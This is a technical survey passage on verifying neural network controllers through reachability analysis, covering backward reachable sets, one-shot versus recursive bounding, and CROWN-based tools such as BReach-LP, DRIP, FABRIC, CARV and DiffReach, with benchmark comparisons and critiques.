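The exact backward set is usually too hard to compute, so safety proofs use an outer approximation and proofs of reaching a goal use an inner one. Swapping them would make both proofs unsound. An outer set contains every state that might reach the target, and possibly others. If the target is unsafe and the outer set does not intersect the initial set, no trajectory can enter the target at that step. An inner set contains only states that are certain to reach the target, but may omit some. If the target is a goal and the inner set contains the whole initial set, every trajectory reaches the goal.

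The distinction remains even for an exact calculation if the plant has disturbances, because the same state may reach the target under some disturbances but not others. Akinwande and colleagues therefore distinguish states that may reach the target from states that must. Outer sets over-approximate the first group, and inner sets under-approximate the second.

These sets generally can't be found by inverting the network, because a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input and a layer's weight matrix can send different inputs to the same output. Optimization avoids the inversion because the constraints that link the state x, the control u and the next state x′ are the same in both directions. A forward analysis restricts x and optimizes x′, and a backward analysis swaps the two.

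CROWN's linear bounds and the ReLU encodings in a MILP both need a bounded input region, but in a backward analysis the input region is what we are trying to find. Each method therefore has to start from a region guaranteed to contain the answer, and a large region makes the bounds loose.

### One step of BReach-LP

BReach-LP, the method of Rober and colleagues, handles linear plants. It gets its starting region from the limits on the control input:

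1. Ignore the network and find a box around all states from which some admissible control reaches the target. This is the backreachable set, and it takes two LPs per state variable.
2. Use CROWN to bound the controller between two affine functions over that box.
3. Minimize and maximize each state variable again, now requiring the control to lie between those two functions. The result is a box that serves as the outer set.

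In a simple example, the plant is x′ = x + u, the one-neuron controller is u = −0.5ReLU(x), the control limits are −1 and 1, and the unsafe set is [0.2, 0.6]. The closed loop halves positive states and leaves negative states unchanged, so the true backward set is [0.4, 1.2].

Since x = x′ − u, the backreachable set is [−0.8, 1.6]. The ReLU is unstable there, and CROWN bounds its output between x and (2x + 1.6)/3. The next state therefore satisfies

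(2x − 0.8)/3 ≤ x′ ≤ x/2.

For an outer set, some allowed x′ must lie in the target [0.2, 0.6]. The upper bound must then be at least 0.2 and the lower bound at most 0.6, which gives x in [0.4, 1.3]. For an inner set, every allowed x′ must lie in the target. The lower bound must then be at least 0.2 and the upper bound at most 0.6, which gives x in [0.7, 1.2].

| Set | Interval |
|---|---|
| Backreachable set | [−0.8, 1.6] |
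| Outer set | [0.4, 1.3] |
| True backward set | [0.4, 1.2] |
| Inner set from the same bounds | [0.7, 1.2] |

To go back another step, BReach-LP uses the outer set as the new target. This brings back the wrapping effect, because a state that leads into the box need not lead into the original target. ReBReach-LP, a variant in the same paper, makes a second pass that relaxes the network over the boxes from the first pass and requires each state to have a complete path through the later boxes to the target. On the double integrator, this cut the error at the last step from 21.96 to 2.74 and multiplied the running time by 2.5. The error is the excess area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states that reach the target.

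### Cutting the region where it matters

The follow-up paper, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, merges the two passes into one algorithm, HyBReach-LP, which adds the path constraints when it first computes each box. The paper also speeds up all three versions by reusing the setup of similar LPs and skipping those that cannot enlarge the current box.

| Method | Time | Error at the last step |
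|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 0.86 s | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | 0.84 s | 4.68 |
| ReBReach-LP | 1.43 s | 2.97 |

A second change is how the algorithm chooses where to split the backreachable set. It samples states, draws a box around those that reach the target, and repeatedly splits the cell furthest from that box. It does not split a cell if no state in it can satisfy the constraints. As in Reach-LP's guided partitioner, the samples affect only the choice of splits. On the double integrator, guided splitting reached the smallest attainable error in about two seconds, while a uniform 12-by-12 grid had not reached it after five. That error is above zero because a path can pass through every box and still miss the true backward sets inside them.

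Guided cuts save far more time in higher dimensions. To prove safety for a six-variable linearized quadrotor with an obstacle in its path, a uniform grid had to divide each axis into five parts, giving 15,625 cells. This took 3,796 seconds at first and 1,365 seconds with the faster LP handling, and guided cuts reduced the time to 28 seconds.

In the quadrotor test, the first outer set was inside the target, so any state that enters the target at the next step must already be in it. By induction, a trajectory that starts outside the target can never enter it, so no further backward steps were needed. Forward analysis over a fixed number of steps cannot prove this.

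However, the target includes only velocities between −1 and 1 on each axis, so the proof does not rule out the quadrotor passing through the obstacle at higher speed. Such speeds may be possible because the control law that the network imitates can change the sideways velocity by 2 in one step.

### DRIP: using the answer as the next starting region

In the scalar example, the outer set [0.4, 1.3] contains no negative states, so the ReLU is stable on it. Running CROWN again over this smaller region gives exact bounds on the controller, and the LPs then return the true set, [0.4, 1.2]. Repeating the calculation is sound because each outer set contains every state that reaches the target, so restricting the next relaxation to it excludes none of those states.

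Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, build their method on this repetition. With boxes alone, the sets stopped improving after five iterations, so they also change the shape of the sets. If the target is a polyhedron A_T x′ ≤ b_T, they apply CROWN to the whole closed loop in the direction of each face. This gives a matrix M and a vector n with

Mx + n ≤ A_T x′ for every x in the current region.

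Any state that reaches the target must therefore satisfy Mx + n ≤ b_T. These inequalities describe the new faces directly, without an LP.

The next relaxation has to cover a polyhedron instead of a box. DRIP writes each state as a weighted average of the polyhedron's corners, x = Vs, where the columns of V are the corners and the weights s are nonnegative and sum to 1. Multiplying by V acts as an extra linear layer in front of the closed loop. A linear function of s reaches its minimum at a corner, so CROWN can still compute its bounds in closed form.

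On the double integrator, these changes together made the error 371 times smaller than BReach-LP's, with no partitioning and a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds. On the ground robot, DRIP split the obstacle into four cells and refined each one-step set 15 times. The result was inside the obstacle, so the robot can collide only if it starts there. BReach-LP had proved safety for nine steps from one starting square.

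Both systems have only two state variables, and the method could require much more computation with more. Each refinement adds a face for every face of the target, and the refined set then becomes the target for the step before. With five refinements at each of five steps, starting from a two-dimensional box could produce a set with 15,624 faces. Many would be redundant, though Everett and colleagues did not need to remove any in their tests. The number of corners is a greater concern because it grows exponentially with the dimension in the worst case. A variant, DRIP-HPoly, avoids listing the corners by relaxing the network over a box around the polyhedron, which makes the sets somewhat looser.

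### BReach-MILP and a fault it exposed

For nonlinear plants, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* introduces BReach-MILP. It first encloses the plant in OVERT's piecewise-linear bounds over the whole operating region and uses a MILP to find the backreachable box. It then recomputes the bounds over that smaller box, adds an exact encoding of the ReLU controller and solves two more MILPs per state variable. Because the controller encoding is exact, the only remaining error comes from the plant bounds and the boxes. Keeping several time steps in one problem reduces the error from the boxes, as it does in OVERT.

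In the nonlinear version of the ground robot, the network outputs a speed v and a heading θ, and the position changes by (v cos θ, v sin θ). BReach-MILP proved this controller safe for nine steps. Unexpectedly, the backward sets extended far to the right of the obstacle, where the robot should have been driving away from it.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* traces this to a fault in the controller. The researchers had represented headings as numbers from 0 to 2π, where 0 and 2π both point right. Just above the horizontal axis the network outputs a heading near 0, and just below it a heading near 2π. The network is continuous, so somewhere between them it must output π, which points left, toward the obstacle. The initial set was on the other side of the obstacle, so the proof still held. If they had used headings from −π to π, the fault would have appeared on the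 left and made the system unsafe.

### FABRIC's outer sets

BReach-MILP becomes slow on harder plants, and it needs limits on the control input to find its first region. DRiPy, the outer-set algorithm in Akinwande and colleagues' FABRIC strategy, does not need these limits. It starts with the entire operating region. It encloses the plant with OvertPoly, encodes the controller as a MILP, and minimizes and maximizes each state variable subject to the next state being in the target. The resulting box replaces the operating region, and the algorithm repeats until the box's volume changes by less than 1% or it has done ten rounds. DRiPy adapts DRIP's refinement to nonlinear plants, using boxes and MILPs instead of polyhedra and CROWN.

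The comparison of DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, a version of BReach-MILP, uses sets that extend five steps back from the unsafe set. Three controllers of different sizes were trained for each plant. The table shows the middle size, which has 300 neurons for Tora, 500 for the car and 192 for attitude control, where the plant is a rotating rigid body with six state variables.

| Plant | HyBReach-MILP time | Volume | DRiPy time, unrefined | Volume | DRiPy time, refined | Volume |
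|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tora | 1.1 s | 0.139 | 2.6 s | 0.157 | 5.2 s | 0.041 |
| Car | 4,981 s | 1,700 | 55 s | 151 | 125 s | 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903 s | 373,000 | 91 s | 25,700 | 1,060 s | 125 |

On attitude control, HyBReach-MILP's set is much looser than DRiPy's refined set, filling about 63% of the operating region compared with 0.02%. Part of the difference comes from the 900-second limit on each solver call, because HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time and had to use the bound the solver had reached. It also needed coarser plant bounds to finish on this benchmark. On Tora, where the time limit was not a problem, HyBReach-MILP was faster and tighter than unrefined DRiPy, and DRiPy's advantage came entirely from refinement.

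### Inner sets by guess and check

For an inner set, Akinwande and colleagues look for a large box inside an outer set and check it with forward analysis. If the over-approximated forward image of the box fits inside the goal, every state in the box must reach the goal. The check alone guarantees soundness, so the method can propose boxes in any way. They test three:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box toward its center until the check succeeds.
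- CRISP samples states in the outer set, keeps those that reach the goal and finds the largest box inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN finds the largest box that contains none of the samples that miss the goal. This takes a MILP, because for each such sample the solver must choose an axis along which to exclude it.

In the scalar example, SHARP would shrink [0.4, 1.3] around its center, 0.85, and stop at [0.5, 1.2]. It would lose the states from 0.4 to 0.5 only because the outer set was loose at the upper end. CRISP can move the center, so with enough samples it would come close to [0.4, 1.2]. If a CRISP or CLEAN box fails the check, the algorithm samples again inside that box, for up to ten rounds.

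The table compares them with a reimplementation of BURNS, an earlier tool by Sidrane and Tumova, again for five steps and the middle-sized controllers.

| Plant | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tora, time | 33 s | 6.7 s | 8.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Tora, volume | 0.00064 | 0.000019 | 0.00038 | 0.0000024 |
| Car, time | 1,524 s | 126 s | 117 s | 36 s |
| Car, volume | none found | 0.0059 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
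| Attitude control, time | failed | 5.1 h | 1.6 h | 4.0 h |
| Attitude control, volume | failed | 0.00013 | 0.00067 | 0.00045 |

BURNS found the largest inner set on Tora and none on the other two plants. It draws samples from the whole operating region, and in six dimensions even 50 million samples were too sparse. The new methods draw samples from the outer set, so a tight outer set also helps find an inner one. Still, the best inner set for attitude control has less than a thousandth of the goal's volume.

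### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC divides the T steps of a problem into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target. It uses OvertPoly for the forward steps. It proves arrival by showing that the forward set at step F lies inside the inner set. It proves avoidance by showing that all the forward sets miss the unsafe set and that the one at step F also misses every outer set from the last B steps. Akinwande and colleagues do at least three quarters of the steps forward because a backward step takes more computation.

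| Plant | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tora | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

FABRIC clearly helps only on the car. It needs a separate run for each of the two properties, while one forward-only run covers both. With its two run times added together, FABRIC is 2.2 times faster than the forward-only run on the car, 1.9 times slower on attitude control and more than seven times slower on Tora. FABRIC could take slightly less time than these sums, because its two runs begin with the same forward steps and could share them.

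The large time saving on the car is also surprising, because FABRIC does only three of the 50 steps backward. Its last forward problem covers seven steps at once, while its earlier ones cover ten. Long symbolic problems are disproportionately slow, so some of the saving may come from the shorter problem. A forward-only run that ended with blocks of seven and three steps would show whether it does, but the comparison does not include one.

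The benchmark definitions raise further doubts. In Tora, the cart's position and velocity circle the origin at about one radian per unit of time, and the test lasts two units. The arm can shift them by only about 0.2 in that time, too little to bring them into the unsafe set near the origin, so every controller avoids it. The goal lies more than three quarters of a turn further round, so no controller can reach it in time. Unless the published parameters contain an error, the time reported for proving arrival in Tora cannot come from a successful proof.

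The published operating region limits the car's speed to between −1 and 1, but the car starts at 1.5. DRiPy ignores states outside this region, so an avoidance proof is sound only if the car has slowed down by step 47 and stays within the region afterward.

Choosing F and B is still a manual decision, and Akinwande and colleagues name high dimensions as the main weakness of the inner-set methods.

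### Exact backward sets

For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, the backward set is a finite union of polyhedra. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) represents this set exactly as a hybrid zonotope. A hybrid zonotope is the image under an affine map of the points in a box that satisfy a set of linear equations, where some coordinates can only be −1 or 1. Each choice of these binary coordinates gives one polyhedron, or none if the equations have no solution. The representation needs one binary coordinate per neuron per step. A five-step example with 12 neurons had 60 binary coordinates, but only 31 of the 2⁶⁰ combinations were possible.

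Building the set takes almost no time because it only involves stacking matrices. For a double integrator with 15 controller neurons, computing five backward sets took 0.007 seconds. Using MILPs to check that they did not intersect the initial set took 0.56 seconds. With their default settings, BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP both raised a false alarm on this problem.

The exactness does not extend to nonlinear plants, whose backward sets can have curved boundaries. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, by the same three researchers (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023), encloses such plants with OVERT or a similar method and obtains outer sets. These can still be nonconvex or in several pieces, unlike BReach-MILP's boxes. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats loops made of recurrent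 networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and lets the user cap the number of binary coordinates. The method ranks the unstable ReLUs by the area of their relaxation triangles and relaxes as many as the cap requires.

With an exact representation, the direction of the analysis does not affect the answer. Checking whether the t-step backward set meets the initial set determines whether any trajectory starts in the initial set and ends in the unsafe set after t steps. OVERT's forward feasibility query checks the same condition. The solver must handle t copies of the network in either direction. A stored backward set is still convenient for testing many initial sets, but each test needs its own MILP.

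## Bounding several time steps at once with relaxations

Reach-LP bounds a single time step quickly but restarts from an explicit set after each one, so errors compound. OVERT limits this by keeping several steps in one MILP. Sidrane and Tumova measured the benefit on a car controller with 100 neurons. With one-step MILPs, the computed sets had 37.7 times the volume of boxes drawn around sampled states, and the analysis took 10 seconds. Multi-step MILPs cut the factor to 3.9 but took 117 seconds. Relaxed problems are much quicker to solve than MILPs, and they might be able to cover several steps too.

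### Recursive and one-shot analysis

*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares two ways of using a network verifier on a closed loop. It assumes that one step of the loop, f, is itself a neural network. Recursive analysis bounds f over the current set, encloses the result in a box or polyhedron, and repeats. One-shot analysis connects t copies of f in series and bounds the state at step t directly from the initial set. These are the concrete and symbolic approaches, respectively, but with any verifier in place of the MILP.

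One-shot analysis can give looser bounds than recursive analysis, even though it never encloses an intermediate set. Chen and colleagues showed this with a ReLU network they trained to imitate a two-dimensional oscillator. When they bounded the network with forward propagation, a relative of CROWN that works from the input to the output, the one-shot box after two steps was larger than the recursive one. With CROWN's backward propagation, the one-shot boxes were smaller.

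They then prove that one-shot analysis is at least as tight for every "separable" verifier. A verifier is separable if its bound is the solution of an optimization problem in which each layer has its own constraints and no two layers share auxiliary variables. The exact MILP encoding, the triangle LP and CROWN's pairs of lines all have this form.

The proof compares the points that each problem allows. For two steps, x₀, x₁, x₂ and all the neuron values in the one-shot problem must satisfy every constraint. The second recursive problem drops x₀ and requires only that x₁ lie in the computed box. Any x₁ from the one-shot problem is in that box, because the box's faces come from solving the first recursive problem under the same constraints. The recursive problem therefore allows everything the one-shot problem allows, so its maximum cannot be lower. It may also allow values of x₁ that no x₀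 produces, which cause the extra looseness.

Adding faces to the intermediate sets removes some of these values. On the oscillator, the gap between the two analyses narrowed when Chen and colleagues used eight faces instead of four. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) adapts the face directions to the system instead of fixing them in advance.

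### Why the result depends on the relaxation

For every value in the network, forward propagation stores a lower and an upper bound, each an affine function of the initial state. A small example shows how this method goes wrong. Suppose x₀ lies in [−1, 1] and the first step gives x₁ within 0.25 of 0.25x₀, so x₁ lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. In the second step, the plant is x₂ = x₁ + u₁ and the controller is u₁ = −0.5x₁.

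Restarting from the box gives x₂ = 0.5x₁, which lies in [−0.25, 0.25]. Backward propagation gives the same range, because it combines x₁ and u₁ into 0.5x₁ before it uses any bounds on x₁. Forward propagation bounds the two terms separately:

x₁ ≤ 0.25x₀ + 0.25 and u₁ ≤ −0.125x₀ + 0.125.

Their sum is 0.125x₀ + 0.375, which has a maximum of 0.5. The range is [−0.5, 0.5], twice as wide as after a restart. The error in u₁ is −0.5 times the error in x₁, so the two should partly cancel, but forward propagation treats them as unrelated. A restart restores the cancellation by making x₁ an exact variable again.

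The guarantee holds for the triangle LP, but it can fail for CROWN unless the slopes are optimized. The proof assumes that both analyses use the same constraints for each neuron, but in practice their pre-activation bounds differ, and those of the one-shot analysis are often tighter. This can only help the triangle LP, because the triangle over a smaller interval lies inside the one over a larger interval. Tighter bounds can loosen CROWN's result, however, because they can change its lower slope. Suppose that one coordinate of the next state is z − ReLU(z), which is never positive. If an intermediate box gives z the range [−1, 1.1], CROWN uses a lower slope of 1 and gets an upper bound of 0, which is exact. If one-shot analysis narrows the range to [−1, 0.9], CROWN uses a lower slope of 0 and the upper bound rises to 0.9.

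Chen and colleagues tested both relaxations on a cart that balances a pole. In the first test, a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons approximated the whole closed loop in steps of 0.05 seconds, and they bounded its output with triangle LPs. The recursive boxes became too loose to be useful within eight steps, while the one-shot boxes were still informative after 30. However, bounding eight steps took 161 seconds with the one-shot method and 3.1 seconds with the recursive method. The one-shot method is slower because its LPs contain up to eight copies of the network, and the verifier has to solve such LPs for the pre-activation bounds as well as for the final box.

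The second test used backward propagation on a loop with a 100-neuron ReLU controller, a plant model that included 50 tanh neurons, and a disturbance of up to 0.05 in each state variable. One-shot analysis was again tighter and took only 2.2 seconds for three steps, compared with 1.0 for recursive analysis. But after three steps, both were too loose to be worth continuing, so the limit was precision, whereas with LPs it was solver time. Like Sherlock's 2018 experiments, both tests cover only the learned networks, not the real cart.

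Chen and colleagues recommend unrolling as many steps as time and memory allow. A common compromise is to unroll a few steps at a time and restart from a box after each block, as in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023). But a fixed block length uses as much computation in open space as next to an obstacle.

### CARV: refining only where the proof fails

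A loose set is enough for a safety proof if it stays clear of the unsafe region. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) introduces an algorithm, CARV, based on this observation. CARV uses CROWN for every bound, and the user sets the largest number of steps, k, that a single calculation may cover.

1. Compute the next set from the current one with a one-step calculation.
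2. If it avoids the unsafe region, continue with the following step.
3. If it does not, look back up to k steps for a set that an earlier refinement has already tightened. Recompute the conflicting set directly from there, and try earlier tightened sets if the conflict remains.
4. If that fails, return to the initial set and recompute a chain of sets, each up to k steps after the last, that ends at the current step.
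5. If the conflict still remains, stop without a proof. Otherwise continue from the refined set.

For example, if k is 10 and the first conflict occurs at step 35, the chain in step 4 consists of new sets at steps 5, 15, 25 and 35. Every set is an over-approximation no matter which calculation produced it, so replacing one with another keeps the analysis sound.

Rober and How compared CARV with three alternatives on a double integrator with a 60-neuron controller and on a ground robot with three state variables, a 70-neuron controller and two round obstacles in its path. The fixed schedule restarts from a box in most steps and adds a multi-step calculation at regular intervals, like OVERT's hybrid schedules.

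| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Ground robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the initial set | 20.8 s | 540 s |
| Every set directly from the initial set | 29.4 s | out of memory |
| Fixed schedule | 1.8 s, no proof | 9.7 s, no proof |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

On the robot, splitting needed 648 cells and all 32 gigabytes of memory. Computing every set from the initial set gave equally tight results but ran out of memory after 40 steps and 390 seconds. CARV needed only one-step sets until step 35, when one touched the second obstacle.

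Whether the fixed schedule works depends partly on k. Rober and How tried values from 6 to 24, and the schedule proved the robot safe only at 8. Longer intervals probably failed because the schedule fills the gaps with one-step sets, which grow for longer before the next multi-step calculation. CARV succeeded at every tested value from 8 upward because it refines whichever set causes the conflict.

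The schedule's success at 8 was also fragile, and it failed when Rober and How enlarged the obstacles' radii by 0.002. Splitting with the same 648 cells still worked for an increase of 0.11, and CARV worked up to 0.20 with k = 10 and 0.29 with k = 24. No method that encloses the reachable sets in boxes could exceed 0.33 on this problem, so CARV came close to the limit. The comparison doesn't show how OVERT's exact encoding would have performed, because the fixed schedule used CROWN too.

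CARV is slowest when it fails, because it tries every refinement first. It also leaves the sets loose wherever they don't matter to the given property, so its output is less useful to an engineer who wants the reachable sets themselves. Rober and How hope to prove that increasing k never turns a success into a failure. This may not be true in general with CROWN's usual slope rule, because a longer calculation doesn't always give tighter bounds.

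### Plant and controller as one graph

The robot's position changes at a rate that depends on the cosine of its heading, which Reach-LP's formula for linear plants cannot handle. Rober and How instead used auto_LiRPA, a library that extends CROWN from neural networks to more general functions. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses the same library and adds a search over cases. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply both to control problems.

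The input is a computation graph, which breaks a function into elementary operations and records which results each operation uses. The graph of a closed loop contains both the plant's sines and products and the controller's ReLUs. Repeating this graph represents several time steps.

Each nonlinear operation gets a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound over the range of its inputs. For a sine, these are tangents or secants, as in OVERT, but with only one piece on each side. For a product, they come from the McCormick envelope, which has two planes on each side. An LP can use all four planes, while bound propagation uses either one plane on each side or a weighted average of the two.

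The backward pass works as it does for a network alone, but also continues through the plant's operations. If a value feeds into two operations, the algorithm adds the coefficients from both, which preserves the link between state and control.

α-CROWN tunes the ReLU slopes by gradient ascent. Since the next state is the output of the graph, the slopes adapt to the plant as well as to the controller, and not to the controller's range alone. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimization can stop at any time.

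With the best slopes, this bound equals that of the triangle LP for the same pre-activation bounds. This is because, by LP duality, a suitable weighted sum of an LP's constraints gives its optimal value. Weighting y ≥ z by α and y ≥ 0 by 1 − α gives y ≥ αz, the line CROWN uses, so searching over slopes amounts to searching over weights. In principle, α-CROWN could reach the one-shot LP bounds from the cart-pole test without an LP solver, although gradient steps may stop before reaching the best slopes.

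### Branching on inputs or on neurons

If the bounds are still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases and bounds each one again. Li and colleagues mainly use input splitting for control problems. The verifier cuts the box of states in half and discards each part once its bounds prove the property there. It can choose the axis to cut using the affine bound a·x + b from the last pass, picking the axis i for which |aᵢ| times the box's width along that axis is largest, since that coordinate contributes most to the bound's variation. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

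The alternative is to split an unstable ReLU into its active and inactive cases, as a MILP solver does. Each case adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0. CROWN has no LP to which this condition could be added as a constraint, so β-CROWN adds it to the bound with a multiplier β. For any β ≥ 0, the minimum of F − βz is a valid lower bound on F wherever z ≥ 0.

In the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], the second neuron's upper line gives f(x) ≥ (x − 1)/2 when the first neuron is active. This bound falls to −1 at x = −1, which is outside the active case, where x ≥ 0. With β = 0.5, the expression becomes (x − 1)/2 − 0.5x = −0.5 for every x, so the lower bound rises to −0.5. Splitting the second neuron as well makes f linear in each case, and suitable multipliers then give the exact minimum of 0.

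The same holds for any ReLU network with a box of inputs. Once every unstable neuron is fixed to one linear piece, only an LP remains, and optimizing the multipliers can solve it. Full branching therefore gives the same answer as the MILP, up to numerical tolerance, but it can also need the same exponential number of cases. The speedup comes from bounding many cases in parallel, with little computation for each, and from often needing only a small part of the search when the property has some margin.

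This exactness does not extend to a plant with sines or products, because those operations stay relaxed even after all the ReLUs are fixed. The GenBaB extension also splits the ranges of other nonlinear operations. The error then shrinks with every split, but for a curved function no finite number of splits eliminates it. OVERT's MILPs have a similar limit, since they are exact only for the piecewise-linear bounds around the plant.

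### Long horizons and large plants

Long horizons are hard for both neuron splitting and MILP solvers because every step adds another copy of the controller. Zhang and Xu point out that the number of unstable ReLUs depends on the number of steps as well as on the network and the initial set. Input splitting handles long horizons better, because one cut through the initial set can tighten the relaxations at every later step. But it takes much more computation when many state variables are uncertain, or when trajectories spread apart and the cells must be very small.

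For reachable sets, Li and colleagues propose repeating one-step bounds, which brings back the wrapping effect. Most of their tutorial concerns proofs that need only one step. The user supplies a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. Let g be one step of the closed loop, B a box of states around the target, and κ a number between 0 and 1. The verifier must show that every x in B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

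- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region of interest
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in B

If so, a trajectory that starts in B with V below ρ stays in that region and converges to the target. For the halving loop, V(x) = |x| works with κ = 0.5. The first condition is needed because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, so the property has to include the curved boundary V(x) = ρ.

Such a proof covers all future time with a single copy of the controller. It is also easier to verify without a MILP solver than an unrolled loop is, because a small graph over a large region suits parallel input splitting. The hard part is finding V, and the region must contain the initial states and avoid the unsafe set. Engineers often train V as a second network alongside the controller. Li and colleagues report that a planar quadrotor model trained with the verifier's bounds was five times faster to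 verify than one trained on counterexamples.

For continuous-time systems over a finite horizon, CROWN-Reach bounds the controller separately at each control update but carries a Taylor model from one update to the next. The model's polynomial part preserves dependence on earlier states, so CROWN doesn't have to process a long chain of networks. However, the relaxation error goes into the interval part, which doesn't preserve this dependence.

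In the 2026 ARCH competition, CROWN-Reach took 10.5 seconds on the car but 58 minutes on the quadrotor, although both problems have 50 control updates and the quadrotor's controller is smaller (192 neurons versus 500). One likely reason is that the quadrotor starts with more uncertainty. In the benchmark descriptions by Sasaki and colleagues, the car's four state variables start in intervals at most 0.05 wide, while six of the quadrotor's 12 start in intervals 0.8 wide.

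Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, also combine Taylor models with CROWN, but run both on a graphics processor. Their tool, DiffReach, keeps only the linear terms of each polynomial and, optionally, products of time with the state. For n state variables, this requires on the order of n² coefficients, compared with n³ for full quadratics. With 72 variables, the most in their evaluations, that is roughly 5,000 coefficients instead of 370,000. They use CROWN for the networks because pushing linear Taylor models through the layers would amount to forward propagation and lose precision.

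DiffReach is fast enough for a robot to recompute its plan and reachable sets while pushing an object. The hour-long MILPs of OVERT and OvertPoly are far too slow for this. DiffReach's speed comes partly from training, because Shen and Chou train their models to have small reachable sets. For the tasks with a learned plant, the guarantee again applies to the model, and not necessarily to the physical object.

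A different approach works for nonlinear plants with few state variables. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) use a network verifier only to bound the control input at each state, given limited sensor error. They then solve a partial differential equation to find the states from which the system could fail. Because each control range applies to a single state, the method keeps most of the dependence between state and control without needing a linear formula for the controller. But the usual numerical methods for solving the equation need a grid over the whole state space, so they become impractical beyond a handful of dimensions.

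An off-the-shelf MILP solver is still useful for small discrete-time loops where the property holds by a narrow margin or the engineer needs a nearly exact range. OvertPoly solved 20 steps of the six-variable attitude problem in one MILP, whereas CROWN's bounds became too loose after three steps of the disturbed cart-pole loop. These are different systems, and CROWN gave tight sets for 40 steps of the ground robot, so the number of steps alone does not determine which method will work.
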